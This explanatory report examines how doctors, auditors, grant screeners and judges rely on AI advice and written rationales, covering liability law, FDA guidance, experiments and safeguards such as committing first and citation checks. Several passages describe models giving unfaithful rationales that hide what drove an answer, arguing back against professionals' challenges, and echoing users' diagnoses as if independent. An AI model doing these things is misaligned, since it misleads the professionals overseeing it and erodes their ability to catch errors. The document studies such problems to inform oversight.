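Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians who consult a chatbot record why they used it, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. A doctor who disagrees with the chatbot has at least as much reason to keep such a record. In the back pain example, a note that the doctor had tested the man's sensation and found it normal would partly justify overriding the model's warning, whereas a note reading "AI suggestion not followed" would prove only that the doctor had seen the warning.

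A doctor who rejects correct AI advice could face more blame if a rationale was saved with it. If the rationale is that groin numbness and trouble passing urine together call for an emergency scan, the doctor can hardly claim to have missed the connection. If the only reason given is that the patient is 60, the doctor has a better excuse for rejecting the advice, although the symptoms alone should have prompted the scan.

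If a doctor followed wrong advice, the AI's rationale could help or hurt the doctor's defence. It would help if it cited a current guideline and the doctor had opened the guideline and confirmed that it said the same thing. But if the rationale stated that the patient had no bladder symptoms when the doctor's own notes recorded them, the file would show that the doctor hadn't compared the rationale with the notes. Judges have already refused to excuse lawyers who relied on persuasive drafts without checking them.

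The faithfulness of the rationale matters less in a claim against the doctor, because the court has to decide how a careful doctor would have interpreted the text. It could matter more in a claim against the developer, where the parties may dispute how the model produced the answer.

A record of the doctor's first opinion can also hurt the doctor. In Bernstein's experiment, the earlier reading reduced blame, but the radiologist was wrong both times. If a doctor had instead first written "needs emergency scan" and then crossed it out after reading the model's reasons, the record would prove that the doctor had recognised the danger. The physicians in the CORA study who abandoned right answers would have left records like this.

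Clyde & Co also advise defendants to preserve evidence about training, the system's validation and audit trails, and any warnings about its limits. Without this evidence, a saved conversation would show what the model wrote but not whether the doctor had good reason to trust it.

### When the claim moves to the hospital or the developer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which sets out how English law is likely to apply to new technology, published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in 2026. Its statements aren't binding, but English judges have adopted earlier ones. The taskforce concludes that existing law can handle most disputes over AI, and that liability must fall on a person or organisation because an AI has no legal personality.

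Under English law, hospitals have a non-delegable duty to treat patients safely, which means they remain responsible even if they hand the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm it had a duty to prevent, even if the hospital wasn't careless in allowing its use. A hospital patient might therefore have a claim even if the doctor's reliance on wrong advice was reasonable. Hospitals can try to recover the compensation they pay from the developer, and Clyde & Co urge them to negotiate contracts that allow this.

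The taskforce also considers when developers might owe patients a duty directly. In its example, described in Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), a company that supplies software that misreads scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that a model writes convincing reasons for wrong diagnoses would find it harder to argue that the doctor should have noticed the error.

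Claims under product liability law, which don't require proof of carelessness, are less promising. Clyde & Co say Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't fit standalone software well. An X-ray machine with built-in AI probably counts as a product, while a chatbot may not. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, plans to examine the definition of a product.

The legal positions described here are mostly predictions based on older cases about human error and medical products, because courts have tested few of them. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, wrote in the foreword to the taskforce's statement that few cases in this area had reached the courts. Deka Chambers point to *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case about ChatGPT, but the defendant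 is the developer, not a doctor who relied on its advice.

### When not using AI may be negligent

The taskforce also warns that professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI. The test, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used it in that context. Clyde & Co describe the taskforce's medical example, a radiologist who doesn't use an AI that is effective at finding tumours. Under Bolitho, other radiologists' refusal to use the AI would not be a sufficient defence if they had no logical reason to refuse.

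The taskforce also thinks professionals who fail to oversee an AI's output are likely to be negligent. A doctor might therefore have to consult an AI that is more accurate than they are and still be responsible for spotting its mistakes. The two duties are compatible, because consulting a tool doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. But once a doctor has consulted the AI, any disagreement with it is on record, and the juror experiments suggest that the disagreement will count against the doctor if they turn out to be wrong.

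Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* separates transparency before an AI is deployed from the interpretability of its individual outputs, to work out when clinicians may, must or must not rely on it. Good test results could justify a duty to consult a tool without settling whether a doctor should follow a particular recommendation. The physicians in the CORA study, for example, would have done better on average if they had always accepted the AI's answers. A patient's lawyer could use that result as evidence, but it would not show that a particular physician was careless to reject a particular answer, especially if the passages cited for that answer didn't support it.

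### The US rule on reviewing the basis of advice

US regulators also rely on doctors to check AI advice. Since 2016, a law called the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, issued new guidance on this exemption. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four conditions, which in simplified form are:

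1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

AI that reads scans, like the software in Bernstein's experiments, does not meet the first condition, but a language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes could meet all four.

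FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose and the information it needs, and by explaining in plain language how they built and validated it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure.

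The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single care pathway for chronic low back pain, if only one pathway is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. It still regulates similar software for emergencies as a device, so a tool built to advise on patients like the man with groin numbness would fall under its oversight.

The FDA interprets the third condition to mean that software should normally offer the professional options, such as a ranked list, instead of directing them to one answer. This is sensible in principle, but radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues often accepted a wrong diagnosis at the top of a ranked list, which gives some reason to doubt that offering options is enough to preserve independent judgement.

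### Whether an unfaithful rationale can pass

The answer depends on whether "basis" means the medical grounds for the recommendation or whatever actually led the software to make it. For software that applies a published guideline, these are the same. In one of FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. A doctor who checks the match has reviewed both the medical grounds and how the program reached its list.

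A language model's stated rationale can differ from what led to its answer. Suppose a referral letter wrongly suggests a muscle strain, and the model repeats this because of the letter. Its rationale lists only two facts, that the patient is 60 and that he recently lifted something heavy. The doctor can check that both are true, but can't tell that the model was repeating the letter, and may treat its answer as a second opinion. The letter works like the hints in the tests by Afolabi and colleagues.

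If "basis" means medical grounds, an unfaithful rationale can pass, provided it gives the doctor enough accurate information to judge the recommendation independently. A good argument for this reading is that a doctor can reject a bad recommendation by checking it against the patient's notes and a guideline, without knowing how the model works internally.

Parts of the guidance support the stricter reading. FDA wants professionals to be able to "clearly understand how the logic was applied for the patient" and wants software to identify the inputs behind its recommendations. A rationale that omits the letter meets neither expectation. If regulators applied this reading strictly, few language models could qualify based on their rationales, because nobody can yet reliably confirm that a model's rationale is faithful.

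The legal test depends on what the software is intended to enable, so a tool could pass it by displaying plenty of reasons, even if they don't help doctors catch errors. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether their software meets the fourth condition. A useful test would include wrong recommendations with plausible rationales and measure how often doctors reject those recommendations. Asking doctors whether the reasons were clear would not be enough, since the radiologists' ratings of helpfulness did not reflect their accuracy.

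## Auditors and other expert evaluators given AI recommendations

Auditors also have to review the basis for advice before they rely on it. Some of the largest figures in the company accounts they check are estimates, such as the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. If an estimate is too technical for the audit team, a valuation specialist may test it or calculate an independent figure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US audits, requires auditors to decide whether the specialist's work provides sufficient and appropriate evidence. If that is in question, they must assess the specialist's main assumptions and methods. They are also expected to show professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically, including evidence from their own firm's specialists.

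Auditors make mistakes in both directions when they use specialists' work. Earlier research reviewed in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found that some auditors accept specialists' conclusions at face value, while others treat contrary evidence in a specialist's work as irrelevant.

### A short or detailed explanation from a person or an AI

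Commerford and Holman tested how 98 audit managers, who averaged seven years' experience, used a specialist's estimate. The managers read about the audit of a fictional insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist estimated that the insurer needed $588 million. The $28 million gap was material, meaning large enough to matter to people who use the accounts.

The insurer's management expected travel after the pandemic to stay 16% below its historical level, while the specialist expected it to recover to 10% below. More travel means more car accidents and therefore more claims.

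The researchers randomly varied whether the specialist was a group of human experts or the audit firm's own AI system, and whether the specialist's memo was short or detailed. Both memos outlined the methods and assumptions, but the detailed one added a section on the factors behind the travel forecast. The managers then proposed an increase in the insurer's reserve, and the researchers treated a larger increase as greater reliance on the specialist.

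| Source of the estimate | Average increase, short explanation | Average increase, detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |
| AI system | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |

With the short explanation, managers proposed about $6.4 million less when the estimate came from the AI (*p* ≈ 0.04). This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. With the detailed explanation, the source of the estimate made no clear difference to what managers proposed.

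Commerford and Holman conclude that detail made auditors rely more on the AI and less on the human specialists, but their evidence for either change is weak. When the source was the AI, the detailed explanation raised the average increase by $3.9 million, but the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about $2 million to a rise of about $10 million. The corresponding fall for human specialists could also easily be due to chance. The paper presents one test as strong support for its predictions, but that test compares only the two groups with short explanations, so it can't show that detail changed anything.

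Even if the effect is real, managers may have been responding to the information in the extra section rather than to its persuasiveness. The section explained why travel might recover, which gave them better grounds for accepting the forecast. Managers who read the AI's detailed memo agreed more with its assumptions, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, but they could have done so because they read it carefully or because it merely impressed them.

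The experiment also had no known right answer, because nobody knew how much people would travel. It therefore measured reliance but can't give rates of over-reliance or under-reliance.

In this case, following the AI meant challenging the client. A manager who distrusted the AI ended up closer to the insurer's own figure, which an audit is supposed to test, so distrust of AI is not the same as professional scepticism. An AI that writes good reasons for accepting a client's wrong estimate may be more dangerous, but the experiment did not include that situation.

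The paper dates from April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The fictional AI was a predictive system, and the researchers wrote its memo. Only 18 of the 98 managers reported any experience with AI systems, so auditors who now use language models every day might respond differently.

### Good advice that auditors discount

Auditors who feel insecure about their skills may reject good advice. Moone (2026), in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes two experiments that Mark Peecher, Sebastian Stirnkorb and two colleagues published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. The researchers argue that when a firm heavily emphasizes AI skills, auditors who lack them feel inadequate and defend themselves by discounting AI-based advice.

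The participants were experienced auditors recruited through major firms in the Netherlands. In the first experiment, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. All then worked through an audit case in which some of the advice relied heavily on an AI system. The second experiment added a group that wrote about their commute, to show how auditors respond when nothing has boosted or threatened their confidence.

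Auditors who had written about their weakest skill discounted the AI-supported advice severely, while those who had written about their strongest skill discounted it less. Stirnkorb told Moone that the effects were strong and consistent. The researchers suspect that many auditors feel inadequate about AI even without prompting. They suggest that firms talk about "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that staff lack skills, but the experiments did not test this change of wording.

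The advice in these experiments was high-quality, so relying on it more was an improvement. The results don't show whether the exercise would help auditors tell good advice from bad. Writing about an unrelated strength gives auditors no new information about the advice, so it could also make them more willing to accept wrong advice.

In an invented example, an auditor receives 100 pieces of AI-supported advice, of which 80 are right, and accepts half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. If the exercise raises both rates to 70%, the auditor accepts 16 more pieces of right advice and four more pieces of wrong advice. This is a net benefit unless accepting a wrong piece does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right piece does good, which it might if the wrong advice hides a large misstatement.

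The experiments varied the auditors' state of mind but not the AI's reasons, so they can't show whether a written rationale would have overcome the auditors' reluctance or made them accept the AI's recommendations too readily.

### Language models in audit work

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments that use language models. Auditors would either complete a task themselves or prompt an AI to complete it. The task concerns a bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay.

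Holmstrom and Peters predict that handing work to an AI makes auditors feel less competent, less in control and less connected to their colleagues. If so, they may put less thought into the next task, even one that doesn't involve AI. The first experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation afterwards. The second would give more senior auditors another audit task and measure the quality of their judgement. Some of the senior auditors would also rank the things that make their work rewarding, to test whether this reminder protects their judgement.

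Answers to these questions would be useful, because auditors learn much of their judgement from the routine work that firms are most likely to automate. But the proposal can't show whether auditors catch a model's errors, since Holmstrom and Peters designed the first task so that the AI could complete it adequately without human correction.

The direct evidence on auditors is therefore limited. Commerford and Holman varied the explanation but used a fictional predictive system, the Dutch experiments varied the auditors' confidence, and the proposed experiments would vary who does the work. None of these designs gives auditors a language model's wrong answer with and without its reasons.

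Such a test would be fairly simple to set up. In an invented example, a model reviews a bank's loans and concludes that the allowance is large enough. Its rationale accurately describes the bank's record of repayments but leaves out a large borrower who has missed the last three payments. The error is an omission, as in the misleading explanation of the torn artery. Every auditor would get the loan file and the conclusion, and half would also get the rationale. The researchers would count how many in each group found the missed payments.

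Auditors can usually question a human specialist about a doubtful assumption, but questioning a language model may be less effective. The D^3 Institute at Harvard summarises research in which professionals tried to check a model's output, and the model's replies disputed their challenges and argued for its original answers. An auditor who asks a model to defend its conclusion may therefore get a better argument for it without any new evidence.

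### Health projects screened with and without a rationale

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment on the effect of a rationale, run with MIT Solve, which funds technology projects with a social purpose. MIT Solve's staff normally reject about half of the applications before outside judges see them. The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 competition on access to healthcare and asked 228 people to pass or reject them.

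An application had to meet five criteria:

1. It is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The project has reached at least the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the competition's question.
4. It relies on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

MIT Solve's staff regard the second, third and fourth criteria as objective and the other two as subjective.

GPT-4 assessed each application against each criterion. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no recommendation, a bare pass or fail recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the rationale. All evaluators could read the full application, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each one. Even evaluators without a recommendation could open an AI-written summary,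 so that condition was not entirely free of AI.

Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were experts, meaning staff, reviewers or others affiliated with MIT Solve. The rest were 113 undergraduate business students and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. Several reports overstate the evaluators' expertise. For example, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 as experienced.

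The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, whether or not they had seen it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the influence came from the recommendation itself. A bare recommendation to reject raised agreement by about 22 percentage points, and the rationale added about five more. When GPT-4 recommended passing an application, the rationale added nothing.

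### Reasons that an evaluator cannot check

Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. They found no significant difference on objective criteria.

In an invented example, a team applies with a phone app that detects anaemia from a photograph of the eyelid. The evaluator can check a claim in GPT-4's rationale that the team has no prototype by looking for one in the application. But no single sentence in the application would settle a claim that the proposal "lacks a convincing path to adoption", so the evaluator has to form an independent opinion when the rationale already offers one. Accounting estimates that depend on forecasts, such as the insurer's travel assumption, are hard to check for the same reason.

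The researchers also tracked mouse clicks for most participants. Evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it recommended rejection on objective grounds, especially if they had seen a rationale. Checking more may have led them to find errors, or evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more to look for support. The researchers did not randomly assign how much anyone checked, so either explanation is possible.

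Lane and colleagues report similar effects among experts and non-experts. Boussioux, interviewed in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, said that experts examined the suggestions more critically but mostly ended up agreeing with them. That is reasonable if GPT-4's advice was usually good, but it means that visible scrutiny, such as time spent or questions asked, is a poor sign of whether an expert would reject wrong advice.

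### Promising applications that evaluators rejected

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, four experts set the benchmark for which applications should have passed. A wrongful rejection in this experiment therefore means that the decision disagreed with the experts' judgment, and doesn't prove that the project would have succeeded.

Accounts of the results agree that rationales did not improve decisions, but differ on whether rationales cancelled out the benefit of the AI advice. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports in an abstract covering 3,002 decisions that evaluators did better with either form of AI advice than without it, and no better with a rationale than with a bare recommendation. Wright quotes a newer version of the paper, which concludes that bare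 recommendations improved decisions and "narrative explanations do not". An organisation that already shows rationales is still better off than with no AI on the first account, but may have gained nothing on the second.

The newer version also found that rationales increased wrongful rejections "substantially", but neither Wright nor Okoone gives a rate. The earlier agreement figures put a rough limit on the increase. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 applications, so a five-point rise in agreement with those recommendations means about three extra rejections per 100 decisions. Some of these were probably justified. Wrongful rejections could have risen by more than three per 100 only if the rationales also made evaluators reject fewer of the applications that deserved rejection. An increase of this size could still be substantial if wrongful rejections were otherwise rare.

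A recommendation from GPT-4 to reject an application also didn't always mean that it had found a serious flaw. Lane and colleagues counted an application as a pass only if GPT-4 gave it at least a 75% chance of meeting every criterion. An application with a 70% chance on one criterion and near certainty on the rest would have received a recommendation to reject. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they chose it partly because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications.

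The newer paper's explanation is that evaluators rely on persuasive rationales instead of checking independently. In the 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more with GPT-4 when its rationales were more persuasive and more consistent across the five criteria. Part of this link may reflect the quality of the applications, because a weak application gives a model more to criticise and is likely to fail several criteria for related reasons. The randomised comparison of recommendations with and without rationales is better evidence that the rationales affected decisions, although it can't show whether evaluators stopped checking or checked and were persuaded.

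MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately, and they discuss it only if they disagree. AI advice could weaken this safeguard by pushing both people in the same direction. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting a good application and each screener rejects it at the average rate in the table. Both would reject it about 14% of the time without a recommendation (0.38²), 36% with a bare recommendation, and 42% with a rationale. The true rates may be lower, since good applications should be harder to reject.

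A wrongly rejected project also leaves little evidence of the mistake, because it isn't funded and nobody learns whether it would have worked. In an audit, by contrast, the more serious error is usually accepting a wrong figure, which may come to light only if the company gets into trouble. In the competition, the rationale had its main effect when the AI recommended rejection, so we can't tell from the results how strongly auditors would respond to reasons for accepting a client's figure.

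### Responsibility for the finished work

Audit firms describe AI as a support for auditors, who remain responsible for the important decisions. The PCAOB's rules on specialists similarly leave the auditor to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Holmstrom and Peters expect that PCAOB inspectors will need new ways to assess how auditors supervise AI-written audit documents and how a firm's quality controls cover that supervision.

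An auditor who overrules an AI would probably leave a record of the disagreement. In the insurance case, the file would contain a memo recommending a $28 million increase, whatever the manager decided. If claims later exceeded the reserve, an investor's lawyer could use the memo as evidence that the manager ignored a warning. Mock jurors blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality when an AI had detected it, but jurors may judge a disputed forecast differently from a missed finding on a scan.

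In 2025, Deloitte Australia partially refunded the government for a consulting report that contained false references. Because the report was not an audit, the refund is not evidence about how well auditors check AI output. False references, like invented cases in court filings, are easy to look up, but a poor assumption in an insurer's reserve is much harder to expose because a reader needs the underlying data and enough expertise to question the forecast.

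## Workflow safeguards and the evidence for each

Hospitals, courts and firms can try to catch more of a model's errors by changing when people see its answers and how they check them. The main trials of these safeguards mostly measured overall performance or output, and they rarely show how often professionals caught wrong answers. A safeguard can therefore do well in a large trial even when there is little evidence that it helps people catch errors.

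### Committing to an answer first

In a human-first procedure, people reach their own answer before seeing the model's. This is meant to reduce anchoring, in which people who see a wrong answer early tend to stay close to it. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis can easily see when the model's answer differs, which gives the doctor a reason to look at the case again.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of consulting AI among 70 US physicians. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its reasoning with the physician's and criticised both. Twenty-seven physicians could see the AI's analysis from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then saw the analysis and revised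 their answers.

Physicians scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising, while those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of committing to an answer first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

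The AI alone averaged 87%, so most physicians could have raised their scores by moving towards its answers, and committing first may have made them slower to do so. The trial included no planted errors, and its averages combine good and bad advice, so it can't show whether committing first protected anyone from a wrong answer. After physicians who committed first saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

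Committing first took about a minute longer per case (11.5 minutes compared with 10.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to a minute and a half and became significant.

The procedure also affected the model's answers. Physicians pasted their diagnoses into the chat along with the case, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the list that was meant to be independent included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the chat. When they weren't, the list included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group only 3% of the time. A doctor who pastes in a wrong diagnosis may therefore see the model repeat it and take that as confirmation. A simple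 precaution is to record the first answer where the model can't read it and give the model only the case.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier American trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 made almost no difference. They attribute their larger gain to their customised system, which is plausible, but the participants also differed. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. The new trial also required physicians to give the model the full case, which was optional in the earlier one.

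Other evidence for having people record a judgement before they see the model's output is no stronger. The skin study found no clear effect of order on final accuracy. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan twice, but they were judging the same mistake, so their leniency doesn't show that reading twice prevents errors.

### Showing the reasons late or on request

A tool can show its answer immediately but hold back the rationale for a few seconds, or until the user asks for it. This gives users a chance to think before they read a persuasive argument, and it takes almost no extra time.

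*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of showing an AI's rationale on 68 members of the public, who each checked six factual claims. Participants accepted the AI's answers in 89% of cases when the rationale appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when they had to click a button to see it. The differences were not significant, but each group had only about 23 people. Based on the published figures, the margin of error on the difference between the immediate and on-request groups is about 10 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

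The researchers also varied the rationale. In their example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. One version of the rationale is correct, while the other places Miami in California but reaches the same conclusion. Across all the claims, people accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. Rejecting the Miami answer because of the flawed rationale would be under-reliance. An experiment on error detection would also need to include wrong answers.

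A closing sentence about the AI's certainty influenced people at least as much as the factual error did. They accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended by expressing confidence and 84% when it ended by expressing doubt. Developers who hold back a rationale but leave such sentences in it may be addressing the less important problem.

Giving reasons only on request could make over-reliance worse. People are probably most likely to ask for reasons when they disagree with the AI. If the AI is wrong, a persuasive rationale can then lead them to abandon a right answer, as happened to some of the medical students in Wuhan. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants didn't first give their own answers.

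### Using the model as a critic

A model can also check the professional's work for slips and omissions. This is human-first because the professional must produce the work before the model can review it.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review patient records as clinicians complete them. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

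*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda Health had randomly given an AI decision support tool to half of the clinical officers. Physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits).

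These are large improvements, but the reviewers saw only the written records. The tool prompted officers to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

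The tool also needed active management. During the first month, officers who saw the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than officers whose alerts were hidden. Penda then told each officer how their record compared with their colleagues' and appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others. It also urged officers to write their notes during the visit, because if they write them afterwards, the warning may come when the patient has already collected the wrong medicine. Penda also had to make the alerts less sensitive, because early versions raised so many that officers might have started ignoring them.

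A later randomised trial measured whether the tool benefited patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It analysed 9,347 patients treated by 103 Penda officers. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of officers who had the tool.

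The trial also shows how often officers disregarded good criticism. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's response to the alert was unjustified. Most of these unjustified responses were presumably under-reliance. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced the tool's effect on patients.

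About 4% of the red alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The overall rates don't show how often officers followed these flawed alerts, which would better test whether they could catch the critic's errors. Neither study varied the rationale, so neither shows whether the colour and suggested action would have worked as well without it.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, although visits were slightly longer overall with it. The model cost about four cents per patient. A critic that interrupts only when it finds a problem therefore adds little time or expense, and it can sometimes catch something serious. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer told NPR that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

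### Steering use towards tasks that are easy to check

Some errors are easier to avoid than to catch. A judge who asks a model to tidy a paragraph knows what the paragraph should mean and can compare the two versions. Checking a model's answer to an open question about the law may require the judge to redo the research.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested training that taught this distinction. They worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes and cites passages from them. They then randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups.

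| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments. It recommended using JudgeGPT to summarise documents and improve text, and warned that open questions not tied to a particular law or precedent are especially likely to produce hallucinations. Judges who took this course shifted their use towards the recommended tasks and away from open legal questions, compared with judges who had JudgeGPT and the general course. This is good evidence that training can change what professionals ask a model to do.

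Judges with targeted training may still have asked more risky questions in total, because they submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those with general training. Unless their share of open queries was nearly 90% lower, the average judge with targeted training asked more of them. Across all users, nearly 60% of prompts were still requests for explanations of law, procedure or legal concepts, and about a fifth were requests to do substantial parts of the judge's work, such as assessing the right decision.

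Districts where more judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate a gain of 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, in a district with a typical share of such judges (about 20%). They could make this comparison only for targeted training, so they can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of having the tool.

The gain also looks too large for the amount of use. If the other judges in a district worked at their usual pace, a 6.3% rise means that the 20% with JudgeGPT each resolved nearly a third more cases. The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month, so that is about 36 extra cases a month. By the fortieth week, judges with targeted training had submitted just over 200 prompts each, or fewer than one prompt per extra case. JudgeGPT may have helped, but other differences between the districts probably explain some of the increase.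 For instance, judges volunteered for the study, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving anyway.

Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate, and the fall was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that faster work did not reduce quality. But appeals don't measure how many errors judges catch. An invented precedent that a judge spots before signing a ruling won't appear in the appeal figures. One that the judge misses may not appear either, because the losing side may not notice it or may be unable to afford an appeal. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but they may take years to appear.

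The judges' written rulings showed no sign of lower quality, but the main quality measure was another language model's comparison of rulings from before and after the training. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with that model about 71% of the time, close to their 73% agreement with each other. A comparison of writing and reasoning may not reveal that a well-written ruling misdescribes a precedent.

### Checking a citation in three steps

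Citations in a model's answer to a legal question need three checks, each of which catches a different kind of error: that the source exists, that its content matches the model's description, and that it applies to the case at hand.

In an invented example, Ana breaks her wrist on the icy shared stairs of her apartment building. Her lawyer asks a model whether the landlord is liable. The lawyer gets the answer that landlords who fail to clear ice are liable when tenants slip on it, with a citation to *Doyle v. Park Court*.

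1. **The source exists.** The lawyer looks up the case and confirms that its name, court, date and reference match. This catches fabrications. Software can do nearly all of this work if it has a complete database, because the answer doesn't depend on interpretation.
2. **It says what the model claims.** The lawyer reads the ruling and learns that the landlord in *Doyle* had known about the ice for two days. The court held that landlords are liable if they know about ice and fail to clear it within a reasonable time. The model left out both conditions, so this is misgrounding. Software can check a quotation word for word and point to the relevant passage, but a program that judges whether the passage supports the claim can make mistakes of its own.
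3. **It applies to this case.** Ana fell during a snowstorm, an hour after the ice formed, and nobody had told the landlord about it. Even an accurate description of *Doyle* may therefore not help her. Software can show whether a later court has overturned the ruling and whether it comes from a court that Ana's judge must follow. The lawyer has to compare the facts, and may need to ask Ana questions that aren't answered anywhere in the file.

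When a program approves *Doyle* at the first step, the lawyer learns only that the case can be found. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) lists Clearbrief, CiteRight and Lexis+ AI among products that audit AI-written drafts for citation accuracy and logical consistency. A firm considering such a product should test it on real cases with deliberately altered descriptions.

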